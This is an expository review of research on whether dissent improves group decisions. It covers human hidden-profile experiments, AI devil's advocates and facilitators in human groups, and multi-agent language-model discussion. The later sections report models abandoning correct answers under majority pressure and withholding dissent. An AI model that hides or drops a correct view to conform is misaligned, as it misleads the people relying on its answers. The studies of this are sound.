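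Brodbeck and colleagues got more encouraging results in 2002. Groups of three chose the best of three candidates 50% of the time when all three members preferred different candidates, but only 5% of the time when one member disagreed with the other two, and never when all three agreed. But if three members prefer three different candidates, one of them must prefer the best, so the groups may have succeeded because of that member rather than because of the disagreement.

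Schulz-Hardt and colleagues solved this problem by adding a fourth candidate, so that the three members could each prefer a different candidate and all be wrong. Their participants, students in Munich, acted as an airline committee hiring a pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each member's sheet listed only some of these points, with three good and three bad for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each rival, so every rival looked better.

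The students memorised their sheets, recorded which candidate they preferred and gave the sheets back. The researchers then used these preferences to form the groups. They told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that they had to reach a unanimous decision. In the 135 groups that they analysed, the success rates were:

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
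|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two prefer one wrong candidate, the third prefers another | 28% |
| All prefer different wrong candidates | 25% |
| Two prefer the same wrong candidate, the third prefers the best | 65% |
| Two prefer different wrong candidates, the third prefers the best | 59% |
| Comparison groups whose members all had the full information | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer. Of the 46 groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong, 12 found the best candidate, compared with 2 of the 28 groups whose members agreed. Karadzhov and colleagues also found a link between varied answers and improvement on the Wason task.

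If one fewer of the 46 groups had succeeded, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Picking one of the four candidates at random would also succeed 25% of the time. Disagreement among people who were all wrong kept them from doing much worse than chance, but it did not make them good at the task.

Having one member who preferred the best candidate made a larger difference, raising the success rate to 62%. This is surprising because that member had no proof, only a sheet with the same even balance of good and bad points for the best candidate as everyone else's. If groups had followed the majority, they would never have chosen the best candidate when the other two members agreed on a rival. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that members can build the proof together, as each adds facts the others don't have.

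Some caution is needed here too, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to prefer the best candidate. Those who preferred that candidate despite an unhelpful sheet may have weighed the facts differently from the others, which could have helped their groups.

### How disagreement changed the discussion

Videos of the discussions help explain these results. Groups whose members all agreed talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the available facts. One of these groups mentioned no facts at all. Its members found that they preferred the same candidate and chose that one. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts. Their members also had a smaller bias towards repeating facts that everyone knew or that supported their own favourite.

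As a result, groups that disagreed said more about the best candidate, even when nobody favoured that candidate at first. Once the researchers accounted for how much groups said about the best candidate, disagreement no longer predicted success. But a longer discussion is probably not enough by itself, because in several earlier hidden-profile studies, researchers got groups to discuss more without significantly improving their decisions.

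Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, gave a modified version of the pilot task to 30 groups of three people who knew each other. In some groups, he created disagreement by giving members sheets that favoured different wrong candidates, rather than by sorting people by their opinions. In the other groups, all the sheets favoured the same wrong candidate. As training before the task, two-thirds of the groups solved a jigsaw puzzle that illustrated a common bias in group decisions, and then heard how to avoid it.

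Overall, 57% of the groups chose the best candidate, and disagreement had no significant effect on the quality of their decisions. Among the ten groups without training, those that disagreed did somewhat better, but the evidence was weak even by a lenient statistical test. With only five groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Klocke suggests that a training exercise urging members to bring up new facts may have damaged trust in groups that already disagreed.

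In the experiment, members of divided groups were more one-sided in what they said, mostly bringing up facts that supported their own favourite, but they judged and remembered the facts more even-handedly. Klocke attributes this even-handedness to each person arguing for a different candidate, so that everyone heard facts that went against their own preference.

Groups also decided better when their members gave fair weight to unwelcome facts, but not when they mentioned more facts. The training exercises led groups to mention more facts but did not improve their decisions. Appointed advocates may fail in the same way if, as Nemeth's first experiment suggests, they get a group to hear new arguments but not to take them seriously.

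### Appointed advocates in a hidden profile

Greitemeyer and colleagues tested this more directly in a 2006 experiment with 28 groups of three students. Half the groups discussed freely. In the other half, each member had to argue for one of three options, regardless of their own view, and the members swapped options every three minutes. After nine minutes, everyone had argued for every option, and the group had four more minutes to decide. The researchers rotated the roles partly to keep members from becoming attached to a position, and partly so that nobody would have to withhold a fact that hurt the option they were defending.

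Each group made four decisions, the first three of which were hidden profiles. The advocates mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew, 44% compared with 38% in free discussion. They also improved with practice, from 37% in the first task to 49% in the last.

But their decisions were not significantly better. Across both kinds of group, only 7% of the hidden-profile decisions were right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. No group found the right answer if none of its members had preferred it beforehand. In nine out of ten cases, the group chose whatever most of its members had wanted before the discussion. The fourth task was easy because everyone's facts pointed to the best option, and 89% of the groups got it right.

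Greitemeyer and colleagues think the members heard the new facts but discounted them. In an earlier experiment, people who had already formed a preference read a record of a made-up group discussion that contained all the relevant facts. Most kept their original choice, and they rated facts that supported it as more credible and more important. Having an advocate for every option does not remove this bias.

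Appointed advocates may still help some groups find the right answer, because the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on decision quality. Its hidden profiles were also unusually hard. Each member's sheet showed six good points and two bad ones for the misleading favourite, against three of each for the best option. In the pilot task, the best option's rivals had only four good points and two bad ones. All three members began with the same wrong favourite in 76% of the hidden-profile cases, so the advocates usually had no real disagreement to build on.

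In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) did find that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on a hidden profile than groups that discussed freely. They expect the benefit to shrink when members' initial information is more misleading, which could explain why Greitemeyer's team found no benefit. Their devil's advocates also caused more personal friction, which Waddell and colleagues warn could make a good decision harder to carry out. They recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism.

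An appointed critic can cause bad feeling in a group, as real dissent does. In the management experiments, the consensus groups were also happier, even though they made worse decisions.

### Both kinds of dissent in one experiment

Schulz-Hardt's pilot task and Greitemeyer's advocates are hard to compare because the tasks differed so much. It is better to vary both kinds of dissent in one experiment. Researchers can form some groups whose members agree and others whose members disagree, then appoint a devil's advocate in half the groups of each kind. This shows whether an advocate can replace real disagreement and whether the two work better together.

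Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared the two in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. They measured how strongly groups preferred to look for information that supported their favoured option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence seems to be part of the reason, since people who discover that a colleague disagrees may become less sure of their choice and more willing to look for evidence against it. An objection from someone assigned to object gives them less reason to doubt themselves.

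*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used the same design to study why groups keep investing in something that is failing. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Groups became less inclined to persist with a losing choice only if their members had disagreed at the start and they also had a devil's advocate.

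This suggests that an advocate can add to real disagreement even if they can't replace it. Perhaps the role makes it easier to keep raising doubts that some members already have. That explanation doesn't fully fit Nemeth's second experiment, where a sincere person in the role achieved no more than an insincere one. But Nemeth's dissenter was a single accomplice with a script, whereas members of the 2009 groups could also disagree with one another outside the role.

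Neither experiment tested whether groups found a correct answer. Looking for evidence on both sides should usually help, but cutting an investment after a loss is sometimes a mistake. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups that cut their investment were acting rationally.

On present evidence, real disagreement is the better choice when an organiser can get it. It has made people think more openly, search for information more evenly and, in Schulz-Hardt's experiment, choose the right answer more often, although Klocke's smaller study only weakly supports that last result. Appointed critics have improved strategic recommendations compared with consensus and brought more facts into discussion, but they helped groups find the right answer in one hidden-profile experiment and failed to in another. None of these experiments directly compared how often groups were right with a sincere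 dissenter and with an appointed one, so Nemeth's claim that sincerity leads to better decisions is plausible but unproven.

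## Can an AI dissenter improve a human group's decision?

Unlike a human devil's advocate, an AI system has no friendships or career to protect, so it can object as often as the group needs. But an AI told to disagree is still an appointed critic, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that objections are less effective when someone has been assigned to make them.

The best evidence that an AI can improve a group's decision comes from Córdova and colleagues, who gave a hiring task to 138 groups of three. Of the groups working alone, 32.6% agreed on the best candidate, compared with 56.5% of those with an AI facilitator. However, the facilitator also summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet members to speak, so we can't tell from this result alone whether its objections helped. In an earlier experiment, the AI's only job was to object.

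### Opposing the group or opposing its AI adviser

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 120 groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The defendants were real, so the researchers could check the predictions against what had happened. Participants first made their own predictions, then saw one from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text, and decided by majority.

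A group in this position can go wrong by trusting its own majority or by trusting RiskComp. The researchers therefore used a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to create some devil's advocates that argued against the group's initial majority and others that argued against RiskComp. Each kind had a static version, which asked three critical questions at the start and then stayed silent, and an interactive version, which challenged participants whenever they gave reasons for the prediction it opposed.

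Only the interactive devil's advocate that argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was small, at 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points. The evidence for it is also weak (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, the chance that at least one would reach significance by luck could be almost one in five, even if none worked. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect, but a direct comparison between arguing against the majority and arguing against RiskComp was inconclusive.

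The researchers deliberately left Black defendants with relatively few previous offences out of RiskComp's training data. RiskComp was right about only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. The critic helped mainly with the other defendants, where RiskComp was more reliable, but it did not significantly reduce how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. Chiang and colleagues note that the critic had access to RiskComp's predictions but not to information about its training data, which might have helped it recognise the cases RiskComp was most likely to get wrong.

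On average, RiskComp was right in 56% of the cases a group saw, so a critic that always opposed it took the wrong side slightly more often than the right one. This did not make the groups less accurate, perhaps because answering objections made them look at each case more carefully. Groups with a devil's advocate wrote about 200 more words than groups without one.

The groups with this critic were the most accurate, but they rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. Other workload ratings were similar. Groups choosing a version by how well the discussion seemed to go might have rejected the one that helped them most.

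### A facilitator that also objects

Córdova's team used a newer model, GPT-5, and let it choose when to send a message. After each new message in the discussion, the model scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it wrote a short message of that kind. It was most likely to object when members agreed quickly without considering alternatives. When it objected, it named the option the group favoured and argued for a different one.

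The researchers told the model not to reveal which kind of message it was sending, but Chiang's participants knew they were talking to a devil's advocate, which appeared in the chat as a red skull. An objection may be harder to dismiss when it isn't labeled as coming from a devil's advocate.

The facilitator was not given the candidates' ratings or told which candidate was best, but its instructions listed the topics each member had private information about, such as teaching or funding. Few real meetings come with such a list, so drawing out the right facts might be harder in most of them.

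In some groups, one AI facilitator wrote to everyone. In others, each member had their own facilitator, whose messages nobody else saw. Under each arrangement, 26 of 46 groups decided correctly, compared with 15 of 46 groups without AI. With so few groups, the true improvement could plausibly be from about 7 to 41 percentage points.

Since only a unanimous vote counted as correct, a group could fail by agreeing on the wrong candidate or by not agreeing at all. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues give for unanimous votes imply the following results:

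| Condition | Unanimous for the best candidate | Unanimous for a wrong candidate | Split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private facilitators | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 |

Most of the improvement came from groups agreeing more often. Unanimous groups were right 65% of the time without AI and 69% with it. The share of groups that agreed on a wrong candidate also rose, from 17% to 25%, which could be a problem for an organisation that treats a split vote as a reason to reconsider.

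Still, the facilitator seems to have done more than push people to agree. About three-quarters of the additional unanimous decisions were right, compared with the roughly one-third expected if it had made split groups settle on a random candidate. But some of the split groups may have had two votes for the best candidate, in which case scoring by majority vote would show a smaller benefit.

### How much of the gain came from opposition?

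More agreement is a surprising result for a devil's advocate, whose job is to stop groups from agreeing too soon. Perhaps members felt more comfortable agreeing once they had considered an alternative. A simpler explanation is that the facilitator's summaries listed how many "exceptional" ratings members had mentioned for each candidate, and the best candidate was by definition the one with the most. The facilitator was therefore doing the group's counting, although it could count only the ratings members had revealed.

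Nearly every participant with an AI facilitator saw a summary. Devil's advocate messages reached 56% of those with private facilitators and 76% of those with a shared one, and prompts to quiet members reached 22% and 59%, respectively. Since both arrangements had the same success rate, the summaries may account for most of the facilitators' effect. The evidence for this is weak, because private and shared messages could also affect people differently.

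Comparing groups that received an objection with groups that didn't would not settle the question either. The facilitator objected when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, so the groups that heard objections probably already differed from the rest. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to randomly switch off the objections in some groups while leaving the summaries and prompts in place.

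The facilitator may also have helped by getting members to share more of what they knew. Groups without AI mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. But groups with private facilitators succeeded just as often while mentioning only 1.9, which was not significantly more than groups without AI.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested an AI that facilitated discussion rather than playing devil's advocate. They asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event, another hidden profile. Some groups had a GPT-4o facilitator instructed to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of pros and cons. These groups shared more information than groups without a facilitator but did not choose the best city significantly more often. Human facilitators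 with the same instructions did not significantly improve decisions either.

Objecting may not be the reason Córdova's facilitator succeeded, because the two tasks also differed. In the city task, every member's information favoured the same wrong city, while in the hiring task one member had reason to prefer the best candidate from the start. Having such a member made a large difference in Schulz-Hardt's pilot task, even without AI. Alsobay's facilitator also used an older model and spoke every 90 seconds, whether or not the group needed it.

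Objections may have contributed to Córdova's result, but the experiment can't show how much. It also didn't test groups in which everyone starts with the same mistake, which is when a devil's advocate seems most necessary.

### Disagreeing with senior colleagues

Sometimes a group already has a dissenter who is afraid to speak. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested whether an AI could make speaking up easier. They formed 12 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors helped decide part of the junior's pay. The seniors' instructions encouraged them to prefer a safe option, while the junior's favoured a bolder one.

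About every eight messages, a system based on GPT-4o identified the majority's view and wrote a polite challenge to it, usually as a question. It also checked that the challenge didn't repeat an earlier point. Each group made one decision with this system and a similar decision without it.

Participants were more satisfied when the AI took part. On a seven-point scale, their average rating rose from 5.10 to 5.55 for the discussion and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the decision. The increases were largest among juniors, some of whom said they felt less alone in disagreeing. The AI did not significantly change workload or how safe people felt expressing disagreement (psychological safety).

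These ratings do not show whether the decisions improved. The groups were choosing whom to promote and which contractor to hire, and neither task had a right answer. One junior questioned whether the AI was worth the extra energy if the group would reach the same decision without it.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 24 groups, that tried to help the junior more directly. Some juniors could send objections privately to the AI, which rephrased them and posted them as its own, mixed with counterarguments it had written. The seniors did not know about this feature. The aim was to let the junior's genuine dissent reach the group without exposing the junior.

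The private channel made the juniors feel worse. Their average rating of psychological safety was 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 among juniors in discussions without AI. They were also less satisfied and felt they had less influence. They reported more mental effort and time pressure, since they had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its next turn. They also typed more text, but the evidence for this increase was weak.

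Seniors often disregarded what the AI wrote. One explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This hurt juniors who knew that the ignored message was their own. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, juniors had less reason to take the group's indifference personally.

This result suggests that genuine dissent can lose its force when it reaches a group through an appointed critic. But only 12 juniors used the private channel, and the researchers did not test whether seniors would also have ignored the same objections under the juniors' own names.

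Juniors in the 2026 experiment were again more satisfied when the AI wrote its own counterarguments. However, their average scores and several interview quotes match those in the 2025 paper. The two papers appear to share the same 12 groups, so the 2026 result probably isn't independent confirmation of the earlier one.

Overall, about 80% of the final decisions followed the seniors' preference. The task had no right answer, so nobody can say whether the groups should have listened to the juniors more. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for accuracy, given that Chiang's most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest.

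In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) found that design students improved more parts of their proposals after criticism from an AI than after reflecting alone. Students who followed written instructions for imagining such criticism also made more improvements, so the benefit did not depend entirely on having an AI opponent.

### AI advisers that really disagree

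An AI can also disagree without being told to. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI models. They asked each person to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. The models were simple decision trees, each right in 70% of cases. They sometimes disagreed because they were trained on different samples of the data.

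People made more accurate predictions with three AI advisers than with one, but five were no better than three. When the advisers largely agreed, people tended to rely on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to follow the majority, while wider disagreement confused people.

The researchers controlled how many advisers each person had, but the amount of disagreement varied naturally from case to case. Models probably disagree more on difficult cases, so the difficulty may explain some of the confusion.

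The experiment tested individuals receiving advice, not groups holding a discussion, but it suggests that a model that dissents only when its own prediction differs has an advantage over an appointed critic. Its dissent gives people a reason to look at that case again, even before they read its explanation. An appointed critic who objects to everything helps people identify doubtful answers only if the critic's arguments are good.

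## Do AI models in discussion correct one another or conform?

AI models can also discuss a question among themselves. If they behave like the students who solved the Wason task together, a good argument from one model should correct the others' mistakes. But if each model moves towards the most common answer, discussion will improve little on a vote and may spread errors.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a procedure that many later experiments copy in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They called it "debate", but it is a form of consensus-seeking discussion, because nobody assigns sides and no judge reads the arguments. Several copies of a language model first answer a question separately. Each copy is then shown the others' answers and reasoning and asked to use them as "additional advice" in giving an updated answer. This step is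 repeated for a set number of rounds. If the copies still disagree at the end, experimenters usually take the most common answer.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy guessed the number of rubies and answered 225 gems. The other worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which makes 595 gems. After reading this, the first copy accepted the 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. One round later, it agreed on 595.

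Three copies of an early ChatGPT model got 82% of arithmetic problems right through discussion, compared with 69% through a majority vote. On grade-school maths problems, the figures were 85% and 81%, a difference within the margin of error. Some groups found the right answer even though every copy had started with a wrong one. But Du and colleagues noticed that the models were rather "agreeable", and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers.

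### Voting often does as well

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared discussion with voting on seven tests, using five copies of a small model. In some groups every copy read all the other answers, in some it read only a few, and in others a central copy combined them. None of these arrangements matched the average accuracy of a vote taken before any discussion:

| Model | One copy alone | Best form of discussion | Vote without discussion |
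|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Longer discussions were usually worse. When every Qwen copy read all the others, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

For Qwen, the vote's advantage came entirely from the two maths tests. On the other five tests, groups in which every copy read all the others averaged 70.3% after two rounds, compared with 69.1% for the vote. Voting works especially well in maths because copies tend to make different mistakes. A single copy solved 81% of the arithmetic problems, but a vote among five solved 99%. Du's vote had only three members, which may be one reason discussion looked better in 2023.

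Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat each copy's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The probability that a copy gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the copy adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five will give the right answer, and adding their answers to the weights gives 6 and 4, which is still 60%. Some discussions drift towards the right answer and others away from it, but the average chance of being right never changes. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

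The proof assumes that the copies count answers and ignore the arguments behind them, so it can't show that arguments are useless. Claidière's students also learned little when they could only see their neighbours' answers, but right answers spread quickly once they could talk. The assumption does seem to fit these small models fairly well, since the average accuracy of individual copies barely changed from round to round.

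A vote after discussion can still be less accurate than a vote before it, because the copies' answers become more alike. Burdea and Woon's students also gave more similar answers after they chatted about easy statements.

Choi's team then tried to steer the discussion towards right answers. When they locked in a right answer as soon as a copy of Qwen gave it, accuracy rose to 82–84%, but this method requires an answer key. Two methods that don't need a key gave the majority's answer extra influence, and they raised accuracy to at most 76.3%, just short of the plain vote.

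When the copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best discussion got 84% of medical questions right, slightly more than the 82% from voting. With a similar mix of roles on maths problems, voting did much better than discussion.

### How groups lose correct answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied groups whose members differ in ability. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest of their three models, followed by Llama 3.1-8B and then Mistral-7B. They tested ten different three-member groups on commonsense questions, exam questions from many subjects, and grade-school maths problems.

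Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions, but six of the ten groups improved at maths. Many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. However, the group of two Llamas and a Mistral lost about seven or eight points on every test, even though most of its members were the stronger model.

During the discussions, the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it. None of Trouche's students gave up a right answer, but they read only one argument and faced no majority.

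Giving way to a majority is often sensible, since a model that disagrees with all the others is usually more likely to be wrong. It becomes a problem when the lone model gives way despite having the better argument. Wynn and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. The models abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in some cases more often. Perhaps they were already aiming for correct answers but could not identify the better argument.

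### When can a correct minority win?

Mansuri and colleagues proposed a mathematical theory of when a group can recover from a wrong majority. Each agent, meaning a copy of a model taking part in the discussion, has a private answer and a public one. Each answer is simply right or wrong. In every round, an agent sees the public answers of *q* other agents. The theory combines four behaviours that earlier researchers had observed:

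- If the majority contradicts an agent's private answer, the agent withholds it and states the majority's answer with probability *c*.
- An agent that withholds its answer then adopts the majority's answer privately with probability *a*. Mansuri and colleagues call this internalisation.
- An agent that states its own answer reconsiders it with probability *ρd*, where *d* is the share of visible answers that disagree with it.
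- An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

Let *Z* be the share of agents whose private answer is right and *Y* the share whose public answer is right. The public answers then change from one round to the next as follows:

Y<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − c) Z<sub>t</sub> + c M(Y<sub>t</sub>)

Here M(Y) is the chance that most of the *q* answers an agent sees are right. If *q* is 3, M(Y) = 3Y² − 2Y³. An agent can state the right answer either by holding it and speaking openly or by following a majority that is right, and the equation adds the chances of the two.

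The private answers change according to a second equation:

Z<sub>t+1</sub> = Z<sub>t</sub> T<sub>1</sub> + (1 − Z<sub>t</sub>) T<sub>0</sub>

T<sub>1</sub> is the chance that an agent with the right private answer still has it after the round, and T<sub>0</sub> is the chance that an agent with the wrong one has corrected it. Both depend on what the agent sees:

| Private answer before the round | Chance of being right afterwards if the majority agrees | Chance of being right afterwards if the majority disagrees |
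|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 − ρ(1 − r)d | c(1 − a) + (1 − c)[1 − ρ(1 − r)d] |
| Wrong | ρrd | ca + (1 − c)ρrd |

Each row of T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>0</sub> is an average over all the sets of answers an agent might see, weighted by how likely each set is.

The hardest case is a group in which nearly everyone is wrong, so that anyone with the right answer faces a wrong majority. In each round, the number of agents who are privately right is then multiplied by roughly

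Λ = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ, where γ = ρ(2r − 1).

The term *ca* is the loss from agents who withhold the right answer and then abandon it. The net correction rate, *γ*, measures how much more often reconsidering leads to the right answer than to the wrong one. Only agents who speak up contribute to this gain, so the equation multiplies it by 1 − *c*. The correct minority grows if Λ is above 1, which happens when *c* is below a critical value:

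c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, Mansuri and colleagues illustrate the theory with *a* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1 and *r* = 0.8. This makes *γ* equal to 0.6 and *c\** equal to 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 agents have the right answer, that each agent sees three others, and that *c* is 0.3. Ignoring the delay of one round before others read an answer, the following happens:

- Thirty of the 100 withhold the right answer, and 15 of them adopt the wrong one.
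- The other 70 state the right answer. Since everyone they see disagrees, they all reconsider, and 14 of them switch to the wrong answer.
- On average, three agents see each of the 70 stated answers, and each of those agents has a one-in-three chance of reconsidering. About 70 agents therefore reconsider, and 56 of them switch to the right answer.

The number of agents with the right answer rises to 100 − 15 − 14 + 56 = 127, and it will keep growing. If *c* is 0.8 instead, 80 agents withhold the right answer and 40 of them abandon it. Only 20 speak up, and they win over 16 others, but 4 of the 20 switch to the wrong answer. The number with the right answer falls to 100 − 40 − 4 + 16 = 72 and keeps shrinking.

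Telling agents not to withhold dissent should therefore make them less likely to give up a right answer. In this example, an agent that withholds the right answer has a 50% chance of giving it up, compared with 20% for one that speaks up. An agent that speaks up may also correct another agent.

Openness may not be enough if agents adopt the majority's answer too readily. With *a* at 0.9, the critical value falls to 0.4, so a group that withholds dissent half the time can no longer recover. If reconsidering is no better than tossing a coin, *r* is 0.5, *γ* is zero, and a group that is nearly all wrong cannot recover, however open it is. Choi's theorem describes a similar situation, in which the copies have no tendency to move towards the truth.

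The critical value applies to a very small correct minority. Above that value, a group can still reach the correct answer if enough of its members started with it.

### Testing the theory on nine models

Mansuri's team tested the theory on a hidden-profile hiring task with two candidates. A shared briefing contained three findings in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Most agents also had two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so their evidence favoured the weaker candidate four to three. In some groups, up to three of the five agents had enough private findings to prefer the stronger candidate. In each of three rounds, an agent published a recommendation and could reveal one private finding, but could not argue freely.

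Some groups received no special instruction. Others received an instruction to be honest, which included the sentence "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." A third set read that the team valued agreement and would evaluate them on cohesion as well as correctness. Agents withheld dissent least under the honesty instruction and most under the cohesion instruction. The further a group's estimated withholding rate rose above its own critical value, the less the group gained from discussion.

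The researchers found the same pattern on two of three other benchmarks. The exception was MuSiQue, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents. The net correction rate there was always negative, which puts the critical value at zero, yet groups still gained a little from discussion. One likely reason is that agents could write any answer, so the wrong answers were not all the same.

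The estimates of *r* were close to 1, so agents that changed their answer after seeing disagreement mostly moved to the right one. The models differed more in how often they reconsidered and how readily they adopted the majority's answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, withheld less dissent than the others, but they internalised the majority's answer so often that they stayed above the critical value under every instruction. Turning reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested this way.

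Reasoning models also tended to reveal facts that supported their own answer. The older and weaker GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion because its groups revealed the decisive facts more often, although they used those facts less well.

These results show a correlation between withholding and smaller gains, so the researchers also intervened on four models. When they replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When they replaced it with the agent's private answer, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models' public and private answers already matched. Telling a model to speak up may therefore do little if its private answer has already changed to the majority's.

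The measure of withholding has a related weakness. It counts every round in which an agent that had privately disagreed states the majority's answer, even if the agent's private answer has also changed, perhaps because a new fact persuaded it. In the reasoning models, the private answer had usually changed too, so some of what the theory treats as silence may be persuasion.

The theory also underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority. Many of those recoveries happened when a member revealed a private fact, and the equations track only answers, not evidence.

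### Telling some agents to oppose

In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate*, Nemeth argued that a group can't get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to disagree. With AI agents, the results depend heavily on the model. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) created HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that Mansuri's team also used. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

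In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an evacuation. The facts they all have favour places that people can reach only by a bridge or a tunnel. Only one agent knows that the river is almost level with the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

Li and colleagues told between none and all of the agents in groups of four to take an opposing stance:

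| Model | No opponents | One opponent | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 49.2% | 49.2%, with one opponent |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3% | 36.1% | 58.3%, with four |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 27.8% | 36.1%, with two or three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 30.6% | 88.9%, with none |

A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did best with three opponents. Li and colleagues suggest that an opponent can stop a group from agreeing too early, but can disrupt a group that already shares its facts well.

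There are reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89% without opponents here, but 55% on the whole benchmark and 17% on a sample of 18 tasks. Opposition might do less harm on tasks where this model starts out badly. The scores are also averages over individual agents, so they can rise without the group reaching a decision. When Li and colleagues told every GPT-4.1 agent to be very confrontational, 26% of the agents' final answers were right, but no group had a majority for the right answer.

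The groups failed mainly because the agents didn't mention the decisive facts. When the researchers made every agent reveal all its information at the start, accuracy on the sample of 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. People in Greitemeyer's hidden-profile tasks often discounted new facts they heard, but these models used the facts once they had them. HiddenBench may make this easier, since a single private fact is often enough to rule out an option.

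A less demanding procedure also worked well. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. GPT-4.1 reached 80% with this procedure, and both Gemini models reached more than 70%. Asking every agent for one objection therefore seems safer than assigning one agent to oppose everything, although the shared facts may explain most of the improvement.

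*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied AI systems in which several agents discuss medical questions. In two earlier systems, the agents settled on an answer without real discussion in 61–89% of cases. Wang's team added a "catfish agent" that objects more freely in difficult cases and more forcefully when the others agree too quickly. With this agent, the rate fell to 17% on one set of questions and 11% on another.

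The system's average accuracy on nine sets of medical questions was 12.7 points higher than the best earlier model's. However, the system also used specialist teams and several rounds of review, so this comparison can't show how much the objections helped.

### Should a panel of judges vote or talk?

Discussion could also help after several judges have read the same debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose which statement they believed, once before reading the debate and once after. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

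Some people then discussed the question for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. The researchers afterwards combined the individual answers into group votes. Reading the debate raised the accuracy of these votes from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident judges were given more weight.

Most of this improvement came from the debate, not the voting. The individual voters' accuracy rose from about 47% to about 61%. A majority vote amplifies such a change. With three people voting independently, the same improvement would raise the majority's accuracy from about 46% to 66%.

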